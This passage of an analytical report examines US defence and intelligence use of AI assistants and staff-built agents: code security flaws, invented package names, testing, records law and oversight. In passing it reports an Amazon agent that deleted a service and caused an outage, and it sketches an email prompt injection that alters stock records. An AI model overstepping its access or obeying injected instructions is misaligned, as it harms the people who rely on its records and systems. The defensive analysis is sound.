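Other kinds of evidence are more likely to be independent. A satellite photograph of the ship being loaded, or records from the port it left, can also be wrong, but probably not for the same reasons as a language model.

### The agencies' case for speed

Agencies want AI because they collect far more than their analysts can read. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* gives the example of the National Security Agency, which uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages. This helps analysts pick out the few that matter from millions of intercepted communications. Without the software, nobody would examine most of these messages, so even a tool that makes mistakes can find things that people would have missed.

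Officials also fear falling behind China. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, raised this concern when he disclosed that the agency had used AI to create its first intelligence report without human involvement. He said "AI co-workers" would be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The Cipher Brief describes the co-workers as helping analysts draft reports, find patterns in large amounts of data and test conclusions.

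The CIA's report is hard to assess without knowing its subject, its readers or how anyone checked it. A daily count of ships in a port, produced in a fixed format from satellite data, would be fairly safe to automate because its errors would be easy to measure. An assessment of what a foreign leader intends would be much riskier. Semafor suggests only that the CIA's report "may be" the first such report written with no human involvement. The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with very little human involvement.

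Faster drafting may not speed up the whole process much. The Cipher Brief points out that an analyst may receive correlations from a machine in seconds, then wait hours or days for comments from other agencies, source validation or approval. Suppose that a report takes two hours to draft and ten to check, coordinate and approve. If an assistant cuts drafting to 12 minutes, the total falls from 12 hours to 10.2, a reduction of 15%. To release the report within three hours, the agency would also have to cut the other ten hours to less than three.

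Some of those ten hours are wasted, such as when a report sits in an inbox, and the Cipher Brief reasonably argues that agencies should redesign the work around the new tools. But the ten hours also include the time when somebody might open the manifest, so managers need to know which part they are cutting. A good first step would be to have software assemble every cited source beside the draft, which would make checking faster without removing it.

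The CIA has already produced a report without people. Ellis described its analysts experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them, so the agency apparently had no settled method when he spoke. The Cipher Brief lists basic questions that remain open, including how much confidence a machine-generated insight deserves and what standards should apply to AI-generated text in finished intelligence.

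Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI is putting analysts under more pressure to produce and distribute reports quickly. They also thought that younger analysts, who are used to these tools, may trust them too readily. The first concern is plausible, since faster drafting can create that pressure in any office. The second describes automation bias, but it may also partly reflect the low opinion older people often have of younger ones. The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment resisted wrong AI advice better than other young people, and nobody appears to have compared young intelligence analysts with their seniors.

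*Artificial Intelligence for Analysis*, an earlier article in the CIA's journal, was enthusiastic about the technology but more careful about where it works. It argued that generative AI seems to do best when the scope of the request, the rules around it and the user's expectations roughly match. Its example was asking ChatGPT for a poem in French about frogs. The user can judge the result at a glance because they know what a poem looks like, but an analyst who asks what is on a ship can't judge the answer that way.

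How long she can spend checking it depends on the decision. A delay of even a few minutes matters if a missile may be on its way. A cargo ship travelling at 12 knots covers only 24 nautical miles in two hours, so unless it was about to reach port, there was probably time to read the manifest before the aircraft took off.

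## Code and automated agents built by staff

An assistant can write a script, a short program for a job such as sorting files or sending emails, but most staff can't read one. They can only run it and see whether the result looks right. By contrast, anyone who doubts a report about a ship's cargo can compare it with the manifest, because both are in plain language.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for accepting AI-written code with little inspection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) applies the term both to professionals and to people who can't program, who may struggle to find security flaws in their own applications.

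Office staff wrote scripts and spreadsheet formulas long before generative AI assistants existed. A clerk who wanted a script had to learn to write it or find a colleague who could, so at least one person understood it. Now an assistant can write the script, and an office can depend on a tool that nobody there has ever understood and nobody is assigned to maintain.

### Calculations that look right

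Suppose a supply clerk wants to know how long her 1,200 vehicle filters will last. She asks the assistant for a formula that divides the stock by the average number issued per day, and it gives her one with Excel's AVERAGE function. In the past 30 days the workshop took 60 filters on each of ten days and none on the other 20, and the clerk left those 20 cells blank. AVERAGE skips blank cells, so it returns 60 a day instead of 20:

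**blank days skipped: 1,200 ÷ 60 = 20 days**

**blank days counted as zero: 1,200 ÷ 20 = 60 days**

Excel shows no error message and 20 days is believable, so the clerk orders filters far too early. A colleague who types zeros instead of leaving cells blank would get the right answer, so the same formula could work in one unit and fail in another.

The clerk could catch this error without understanding the formula by trying it on two days, with ten filters on one and a blank on the other. The average should be five, but the formula gives ten. The test has to resemble her real data, because the error wouldn't show up without blank cells.

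It is unclear how often current assistants make such mistakes in office spreadsheets. In the small British test of Copilot, people using it were less accurate in Excel than people without it, but the product has changed a lot since then.

### Security flaws in code that works

Code can perform its task and still let an attacker in. For example, a log-in page might accept every correct password but also accept an empty one.

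Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, tested scripts that office staff might ask for. They had ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each write three scripts: one to collect prices from a website, one to email a list of people, and one to sort new files into folders. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, then reviewed the scripts and found security flaws in all nine. In every email script, someone could tamper with the message by putting text in the list of recipients.

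The total of 45 flaws is not very informative, because the researchers asked for no more than five per script and all nine scripts reached that limit. The limit also helps explain why the three products did about equally badly. Some flaws were minor, such as leftover code that did nothing.

Benchmarks that run the code and test whether it is secure provide better evidence. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 186 requests to add a feature to existing software. The system that most often produced working code, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, did so for 57% of the requests, but its code both worked and was secure for only 11.8%. Endor Labs, a software security company, has since run the benchmark on newer models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced working code for 87.2% of the tasks and code that was also secure for 37.4%, while GPT-6 Astra managed 82.1% and 34.1%.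 Endor Labs has a commercial interest in the subject, but its figures show clear progress, with the secure share of working solutions rising from about a fifth in the first test to more than two-fifths for the newer models.

These results don't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had first written with a security flaw and later fixed, so the original human versions would have scored zero for security. Most such benchmarks have no matching human code to compare against, according to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026).

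Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, used AI tools to look for flaws in 200 publicly available web applications written almost entirely by AI, then checked the likely flaws themselves. They confirmed 1,186 flaws, about two-thirds of them serious, and found at least one in 182 of the applications (91%). Short scripts can also be unsafe. Applications with up to 5,000 lines of code had fewer flaws each than the largest ones, but almost four times as many per line.

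Other estimates of how often AI-generated code is flawed vary widely. *Broken by Default* (2026) used mathematical checks on code from seven mostly older or smaller models and found flaws in 55.8% of it. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study that found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of the files it examined from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

| Source | Material | Share with a security flaw |
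|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Working solutions to tasks people once got wrong | 79% |
| Endor Labs | The same benchmark, with Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% |
| *Broken by Default* | Answers to 500 prompts by each of seven models | 56% |
| Deng and colleagues | 200 web applications | 91% |
| *Securing AI-Generated Code* | 7,703 files on GitHub | 12% |

The figures in the last two rows differ less than they seem to. If 12% of files have a flaw and flaws occur independently across files, an application with 20 files has a 92% chance of containing at least one flawed file.

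Deng and colleagues' applications were also on the public internet, where anyone could attack them. To exploit a file-sorting script on an office computer, an attacker first has to get a file into the right folder. That is a real obstacle, but a much smaller one if the script takes its files from a shared mailbox.

People who write code with an AI assistant may not notice that it is insecure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes a study by Perry and others in which people with an assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

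Asking for secure code helps less than it first appears. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports an experiment with 28 web applications. When the researchers supplied a list of security requirements, the share of working programs that were secure rose from 65% to 86% in one run. But fewer programs worked, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18 of the 28. Reminders written to match the tests raised that number to 23, but a clerk who could write them would probably already know how to make the code secure.

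### Packages that don't exist

Most programs use packages, which are ready-made code that the computer downloads by name from a public registry. An assistant's code sometimes includes the name of a package that doesn't exist. The download usually fails, but anyone can register an unused name for free. An attacker can therefore ask popular models for code, collect the nonexistent package names in their answers, and upload malicious software under one of them. Anyone who then follows an assistant's suggestion to use that package installs the malicious software. Security specialists call this slopsquatting.

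Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript, then checked the recommended packages against lists from the two main registries. The packages did not exist in 5.2% of recommendations from commercial models and 21.7% from open-source models, and the models produced 205,474 different false names in total. The researchers also reran 500 of the prompts that had produced a false name, each ten times. In 43% of cases, the same false name appeared every time, which makes it easier for an attacker to predict what a victim will install.

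In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same kinds of question to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names they gave against the live registries. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the names, about the same as the best commercial models two years earlier. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' products.

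Attackers have not yet made much use of the package names that models invent. Churilov's list of 104 shared names was accidentally public for about six months, but in that time someone published a package under only one of them, and it was empty. People registered about 1% of all 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malicious software. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malicious software before the registries removed it.

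As a rough estimate, suppose staff ask for 1,000 Python programs. In Churilov's tests, about 5% of such answers contained an invented package name, which would mean about 50 programs. If 1% of those names have since been registered, 0.5 programs on average would install a stranger's package, which may be harmless. The risk per program is small, but a malicious package can do anything its user can do.

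Organisations can guard against invented package names by letting staff install packages only from an approved list. An invented name then fails even if an attacker has registered it. Checking that a package exists doesn't help, because the attacker's package exists too. Retrieval is a weaker defence than an approved list. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that retrieval reduced the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models, some of them very small.

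### When the author is posted elsewhere

A tool can also start giving wrong results without anyone changing it. Suppose a sergeant writes a script that reads current stock levels from the third column of a weekly file from headquarters. He moves to another base, and a year later headquarters adds a column, so that the third column now lists the minimum stock of each item. The script reads those figures as current stock, and the sergeant's successor doesn't know the script exists.

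Agents will often lose the person who built them, because staff change jobs every few years. Staff have used GenAI.mil to build more than 100,000 of these assistants, which can take steps themselves, such as searching files, running code or sending messages. If a quarter of the builders moved each year, about 26,000 agents would lose their builder within 12 months. The Pentagon has also lost staff through a resignation programme, including "some really, really good people", as Jacob Glassman put it in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). He suggested AI as a way for the remaining staff to cope, but some of the tools they build will soon need new owners too.

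Some tools are unfinished when their author stops working on them. Deng and colleagues found an application that let people log in without checking their password. The check was marked in the code as a task for later, once the database had a place for passwords, but nobody went back to add it. The researchers traced 50 of the 1,186 flaws to forgotten tasks like this, and 90% of those 50 were serious.

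Staff who inherit an old script can ask an assistant what it does, which is an advantage over the undocumented spreadsheets of the past. But the explanation is not a reliable check that the script is correct. Salesforce reports that leading models often fail to find the fault in nearly correct code, even though they score above 90% on standard code-writing tests.

### What agents on GenAI.mil can do

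Google added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil in March 2026. The tool lets users build agents without programming, by describing the task in ordinary language. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports an official's count of over 103,000 agents by mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool became available, and 1.1 million sessions. A session is one person using one agent once.

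That is only about 11 sessions per agent. The popular ones may have had thousands each, so people probably tried many of the others only once or twice. Use may also have slowed after the launch, since 1.1 million sessions in five weeks is 220,000 a week and the official put the current average at about 180,000. MeriTalk reported that ChatGPT and Grok later brought similar features to the site, including custom GPTs and reusable "playbooks".

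The agents may handle controlled unclassified information. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, they can take in various data sources, carry out multi-step tasks, and be shared directly with a whole team. Most of the published examples produce text. The popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation requires. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) adds meeting notes and award submissions. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes an even narrower agent, which answers from a single official document such as the rules on dress and appearance. Any airman can check its answers against that document.

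It is less clear what else the agents can change. If GenAI.mil still can't work inside an inbox, the agents can't answer emails there. Kelly's announcement for Google does not specify whether a shared agent has the permissions of its author or of the person using it. If it has the author's, a colleague could ask it about files that only the author may open.

The official told Breaking Defense that the Level 5 authorisation shows the agents meet "rigorous security controls". That claim is reasonable for the platform, but the people who authorised the platform can't have examined agents that staff had not yet built.

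### An agent that updates a stock table

Suppose a supply office builds an agent that reads units' stock reports in a shared mailbox and enters the figures in a table. Every night, an ordering program reads the table and orders any item that has fallen below its minimum.

A sergeant replies to last month's email with "Same as below, but we've run out of 24-volt batteries". The old list under his message shows 60 batteries.

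1. The agent gives the model the sergeant's message and the old list.
2. The model misses the exception and answers that the unit has 60 batteries.
3. The agent writes 60 in the stock table.
4. The ordering program compares 60 with the minimum of 20 and orders nothing.
5. The next week, two trucks can't leave because they need new batteries.

The error was still only a wrong answer after step 2, and it led to a wrong action because the agent had write access to the stock table. If the agent could only read the mailbox and suggest an update, a clerk could compare the 60 with the sergeant's email before the ordering program used it.

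Write access also gives outsiders some control over the table. Anyone who can email the mailbox could hide an instruction in a message (prompt injection) and perhaps change the recorded fuel stock without logging in.

Having a clerk approve every update is safer, but 200 updates a day at one minute each would take more than three hours, and she might soon stop reading the emails. Ordinary software could accept small changes and send her only the large ones. That would catch an agent that wrote 6,000 instead of 60, but it would miss the wrong figure for the sergeant's batteries, because it is the same as last month's. To find that error, she would have to compare a sample of the unchanged figures with the emails, or somebody would have to count the batteries.

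Even professional developers have given agents too much access. Breaking Defense cites a report that an Amazon agent, which did not need anyone's approval, deleted a software service to rebuild it and caused a 13-hour outage.

### Controls that fit the tool

The best argument for letting staff build their own tools is that nobody else will solve their small problems. A clerk who spends half an hour a day renaming attachments could save about 110 hours a year with a simple script, but a central IT department would rightly put the payroll system first. If she needed a committee's approval, she would probably keep renaming files by hand or run the script without telling anyone.

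The Pentagon has not measured this benefit well. Glassman told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for it, and compared the task to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. He may be right about the total benefit, but the clerk could easily time her own job before and after.

The controls should depend mainly on what a tool can change and how many people rely on it. Agents are easy to inventory, because staff build them on one site and software can list them automatically. Scripts and formulas on individual computers are harder to find, so the owners of shared ones would have to register them. Each entry should name a person and a post, such as "supply sergeant", so that the tool passes to the next holder of the post.

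An expiry date helps when the handover fails. The stock agent could lose its write access after six months unless its owner renewed that access, and stop completely a month later. The office would need advance warning, since a tool that suddenly stops during an exercise can do as much harm as one that makes errors.

Least privilege means giving a tool only the access it needs for its job. The stock agent needs to read one mailbox and write to a list of proposed changes. It should have its own account. If it used the sergeant's account, it could also open his other files, and might keep that access after he left. Kahn and Hastings warn that office scripts often inherit all the permissions of the person who runs them.

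New tools should first run in an isolated environment, with copies of the data and no connection to other systems. A malicious package could then damage only the copies. Isolation would not prevent a wrong average, so the clerk could also run the formula there alongside her old method for a month and compare the results.

Code review is the control that takes the most staff time. If a programmer spent an hour on each of 103,000 agents, the work would take about 53 people a full year. If only 5% of the agents could change records or send messages, reviewing just those would take fewer than three people. The reviewer should check an agent's instructions and permissions as well as any code, because the flaw in the stock agent was a permission.

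The IT department can also prevent some flaws by choosing a good framework (a standard set of code to build on) for all staff, since a clerk can't judge one. In a small test in April 2026, Amplifying had two AI agents write web applications with two frameworks. The applications met 92–96% of basic security requirements with one framework and only 73–75% with the other.

The clerk's filter formula needs very little of this while only she uses it, and the two-day test is probably enough. If the whole brigade starts ordering filters from her spreadsheet, it needs an owner, an expiry date and someone who knows how AVERAGE treats blank cells.

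## Who tests the assistants, keeps the records and answers for mistakes

The clerk can check her formula in a few minutes, but she has no way to test the model that produced it. The Pentagon could test each model once for everyone before releasing it, but so far the only check it has publicly described for models on GenAI.mil is for security.

### What accreditation tests

Before a government system goes live, assessors examine its security and a senior official signs an authority to operate, accepting any security risk that remains. Most of the assessors' questions, such as how quickly administrators install security updates, have fairly clear answers.

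Reviewers can answer the security questions without reading the assistant's memos, so an assistant that got every travel regulation wrong could pass as long as outsiders couldn't read its answers.

Testing accuracy takes different people and materials. Someone has to collect typical questions from staff, find the documents that contain the right answers, and pay experts to mark the results. The outcome is a percentage rather than a pass or fail, so an official has to decide whether it is good enough for each kind of work. For example, 95% of memos on travel rules might be free of mistakes, but only 80% of those on contracts. The Impact Levels don't help with this decision because they grade how sensitive a system's data may be.

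In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth asked CDAO to make more use of "reciprocity", GovCIO Media & Research reports. Under reciprocity, one part of the department accepts another's authority to operate instead of repeating the assessment. This can save months and makes sense for encryption, which works the same way in the Navy as in the Army, but it would make less sense for accuracy, because an assistant that does well on Army leave rules may do badly on the Navy's.

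The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an independent office that tests whether major weapons work. Hegseth ordered cuts to the office in May 2025, and it lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The office has since taken its reports off its public website, and readers now need a common access card to see them. An official said the reason was that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. That worry is reasonable, but the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. After such large cuts, the office is unlikely to take on testing chatbots as well.

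Without a central test, users have to check the assistants themselves. The Department of the Interior's generative AI policy (2026) requires staff to validate the accuracy of a model's output and warns that more consistent answers are not necessarily more reliable. This is good advice for a single memo, but it leaves thousands of employees to discover a model's faults separately, and mostly by accident, when one test could have identified those faults for everyone.

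### Thirty days for a new model

The January strategy makes retesting more urgent because it aims to replace models quickly. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, says CDAO must set up a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables" the latest models to reach users within 30 days. This is a little looser than the strict deadline of 30 days from a model's public release that news reports often describe. Thirty days looks unrealistic for a new supplier, since work on a ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information began in February 2026 and staff got it at the end of August. But once a supplier is on the site, replacing one of its models with the next should be much faster.

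Thirty days is enough time to test accuracy if the department has the questions, sources and experts ready on the day the new model arrives. Suppose the old model makes mistakes in 5% of routine memos and the new one in 8%. If experts check 400 memos from each, they will probably not be able to show that the new model is worse. For an 80% chance of showing it, they need about 1,060 from each. At half an hour per memo, checking all 2,120 takes 1,060 hours, or about 27 people for one week, which an organisation of three million can spare.

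A month is too short to learn whether reviewers become less careful once they get used to a better model. Nobody can retest all 103,000 agents that staff had built by mid-April, and an agent that its builder tested in April may run on a different model in June and follow the same instructions differently. The owners of important agents could keep 20 real examples with the correct results and run them again after each change. Keeping the old model available for a few weeks would also help.

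The strategy gives managers little reason to do any of this. Under the heading "speed wins", it requires CDAO to measure how quickly each priority project deploys its tools and report the results monthly to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. An official who refuses a request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to him. The published summaries include no similar requirement for someone who releases a model without testing its accuracy.

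### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon doesn't build these models, so it depends on suppliers to allow its uses, fix faults and keep the models running. In early 2026 it broke with Anthropic, which says Claude was the first frontier model on classified US networks.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who sets the limits on military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic asked for two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. A few days later Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed him to keep Claude out of military contracts. The government normally reserves this label for companies with ties to foreign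 adversaries.

The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation because it would break the terms of use. If a model refused a request in the middle of an operation, people could die. Michael has also complained that the terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes, perhaps because he was talking about its terms of service and the company was describing its negotiating position.

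Anthropic replies that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, where they would endanger American troops and civilians, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also argues that the government punished it for saying so publicly.

Each side has won once in court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under one of the laws. She called it unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The Pentagon may still stop using Claude and choose another supplier, but it may not tell other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or tell contractors to end unrelated business with it, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

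On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the California case requires a bad motive by the supplier, and the judge found none. The appeals court read the other law as requiring only that Hegseth's concern be reasonable. The dissenting judge thought it also required malice.

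Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) is more critical of the ruling. The firm points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government model after delivery, and that the company had resolved the earlier refusals. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

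*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reported on 15 October that Anthropic had asked the appeals court to reconsider. The dispute was still open on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, when Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses. It also cites CNBC's report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

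The court's point about updates applies equally to Google, OpenAI and xAI, because they also train their own models and send new versions. An analyst may not notice that an update has made a model's answers less accurate, and a policy of fielding new models within 30 days brings more updates. The Pentagon could fairly answer that only Anthropic had announced uses it would not allow, but an analyst notices immediately if a model refuses to help.

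GenAI.mil has three suppliers, so the loss of one would not leave staff without an assistant. The department can make it easier to switch suppliers by keeping its test questions and the instructions for its agents in its own files, and by requiring suppliers to give notice before they change or retire a model. It may also have to switch because of a government decision. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

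### Who answers for a document, and who has to know

The officer who signs the travel memo is responsible for it, whether a person or an AI assistant drafted it. Civilian agencies apply the same principle. The US National Archives (2025) requires its staff to review and validate everything its approved assistant produces. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, does not allow any decision that affects a customer to be based solely on Copilot's output, according to its *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

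Blaming the officer is fair when she could have found the mistake, such as a deadline that isn't in the regulation. It is less fair if the department replaced the model overnight without telling her, or if her command gave her four minutes for each draft. The people who made those decisions should share the blame, but they can be hard to identify. Military Times reports that at a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon said the department often struggles with a lack of clarity about who is responsible for what.

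Staff may not have to tell readers that an assistant helped. The National Archives' rules on federal records don't require it, though individual agencies and commands can set stricter rules. An agency keeps a report written with AI under the normal rules for reports, and "the fact that AI was used is secondary". Public inventories list the AI tools an agency has, such as the 367 systems at the Department of Veterans Affairs, but don't identify the letters staff wrote with them.

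Requiring staff to disclose every use of an assistant would probably achieve little. If most staff used one every week, most documents would carry a disclosure label, and readers would soon ignore it. Readers would learn more from a note beside each claim that has no source except the assistant. The police document about Maccabi Tel Aviv would have needed only one such note, beside its reference to a football match that never took place.

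### Prompts and drafts as official records

If the travel memo turns out to be wrong, the quickest way to find out why is to read what the officer asked and what the assistant replied. The law on official records partly determines whether anyone can still do that a year later.

The general rule in the United States, set by the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, is that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt or an answer can become one if, for example, staff rely on it for a decision, send it to colleagues or put it into an agency system. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the memo to 21 August 2026.

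In one of the memo's examples, an employee asks an AI platform about possible topics for a white paper, then changes her subject and never uses the answers. Her chat is probably not a record, even if the platform saved it. In another example, a platform logs everything that staff do on it. Keeping the log does not make it a record, but any part that the security office uses to investigate an employee becomes one.

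The officer's prompts would probably be records if her office had saved them and used them for the memo. But they might count as "intermediary" records, which an agency may destroy once the final document exists. The agency could then keep the memo for years but lawfully delete, the same day, the conversation that would explain its mistake. This hardly matters for a travel memo. An intelligence agency would do better to keep the prompts behind a report for as long as the report itself, because someone investigating a case like the Chinese ship would want to see what the analyst asked.

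Under the memo, information stored only on the systems of a public chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude does not necessarily count as "received" by an agency unless someone downloads it or otherwise saves it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes. An employee who uses a public chatbot instead of the approved assistant may therefore leave fewer official records than a colleague who follows the rules.

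Each agency decides where personal convenience ends and official business begins, a boundary that Wilkinson (2026) calls a grey area in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. She reported on a letter from Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia. They had read that President Trump spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, including about how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president. They argued that such conversations fall under the Presidential Records Act, which makes a president's official records public property, and asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November.

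The Army had gone further a year earlier. The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) tells the owners of AI systems to capture prompts and answers, and to document how they decide which ones are official records. The public can request these records under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts classified information and some internal deliberations. The memo is somewhat inconsistent, because one paragraph treats all user interactions as official records and the next tells owners to determine which ones are. It also assigns most of these duties to system owners. CDAO runs GenAI.mil, so the Army cannot carry out these duties alone when its officers use that system.

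British law has a simpler test, which is whether the organisation holds the information. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the prompts staff write for work and the output they generate with AI are subject to the Freedom of Information Act. If the tool keeps past conversations, the organisation has to search it when a request covers them. It can't withhold an AI-generated answer on the grounds that it is wrong, although it should explain its doubts. So the abandoned research for a white paper, which is probably not a record under US rules, could be subject to a request in Britain.

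In March 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used the Act to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister's ChatGPT prompts* compares the case with the letters that the future King Charles wrote to ministers, which the government fought for a decade to keep secret. The legal issue is similar, because prompts that shape policy may be of public interest even if the person who typed them considered them private.

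People can use their right to request a conversation with an assistant only while a record of it exists. The ICO deletes its own staff's Copilot prompts and answers after seven days, so a journalist who asks in the second week will get only what someone moved to the filing system. ICO guidance tells organisations to move official information there, but deleting information is an offence only if someone does it to defeat a request. Deletion after seven days limits what a thief could steal, but seven days is too short for tracing an error discovered a month later. An organisation that moved older prompts to separate storage would have to search that storage too when it received a request.

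Ministers have left the details to departments. In *Public Sector*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Feryal Clark (2025) confirmed that a department's duty to manage its records under the existing code of practice applies when it uses AI for government business. Australia's guidance is more specific. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* tells agencies to decide, according to risk, which outputs to keep and which of the associated prompts, inputs and sources. This is the best of the three approaches for finding errors, because a prompt is much less useful if nobody knows which documents the model was given.

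### The Government Accountability Office's findings

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its review of the Pentagon's responsible AI work on 14 October 2026. It found that the division in charge of the work had filled three of its ten posts in February, and that 29 of the 64 planned actions were incomplete in April. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while CDAO, the division's parent office, was being restructured.

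A working council meant to coordinate responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the division was busy writing guidance on generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department said they had problems during that time that closer cooperation could have eased. The council still had no charter, so GAO warned that it could lapse again.

For the review, GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten projects, out of more than 300, that use AI for purposes such as identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. It did not test GenAI.mil or any assistant. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six officials had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI principles,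 and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers.

These answers can't be turned into an error rate for office memos. But the division that should be spreading knowledge about responsible AI through the department has seven empty posts and millions of new users to reach.

The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and deal with the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on earlier recommendations, such as setting a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly accepted that recommendation and sent GAO a plan for it in August 2024, but had given no further information by September 2025.

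The restructuring may weaken oversight. Until August 2025, CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-highest official, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. It is now part of Michael's research and engineering office. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change lets CDAO move much more quickly, and he is probably right. But Michael also receives the monthly figures on speed, so anyone in the responsible AI division who wants to hold back a model would have to ask the person with the strongest reason to release it.

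### The senators' letter

On 21 September, three days after CNN's story about the Chinese ship, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. They asked for the departments' inspectors general, the internal watchdogs, to investigate immediately with unrestricted access, and for more public disclosure of the findings. Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use* quotes much of the letter.

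The senators cited the ship and a strike in Minab, Iran, in which a targeting platform reportedly used outdated geographical data. A targeting platform is a different kind of system from an office assistant, and outdated map data is a different fault from an invented cargo. The senators also asked about other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting that the government had not disclosed. They argued that strong tradecraft standards should ensure that no intelligence report contains AI-generated errors. No standard can prevent every error, whether by AI or by people, but analysts would have caught many if they had followed the existing standards.

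The letter relies entirely on press reports. All three senators are Democrats in a Republican-controlled Senate, so they can't compel anyone to answer. An inspector general can decline such a request or take months to publish anything, and much of a report about signals intelligence would be classified. A useful inquiry into the ship would obtain the analyst's prompts and the chatbot's sources, then establish who had opened them and when. It could do this only if someone preserved the conversation.

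### The rules now in force

No single law governs these assistants in the United States. Staff and managers have to combine several documents.

| Document | Date | Applies to | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI memo | 2021 | Pentagon | Six principles, including oversight, verification and monitoring |
| Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget | April 2025 | Federal agencies, but not national security systems | Faster use and purchase of AI, with safeguards for "high-impact" uses |
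| AI Acceleration Strategy | January 2026 | Pentagon | Speed, including new models within 30 days |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | June 2026 | Defence and intelligence agencies | Faster adoption, with assurance and accountability |
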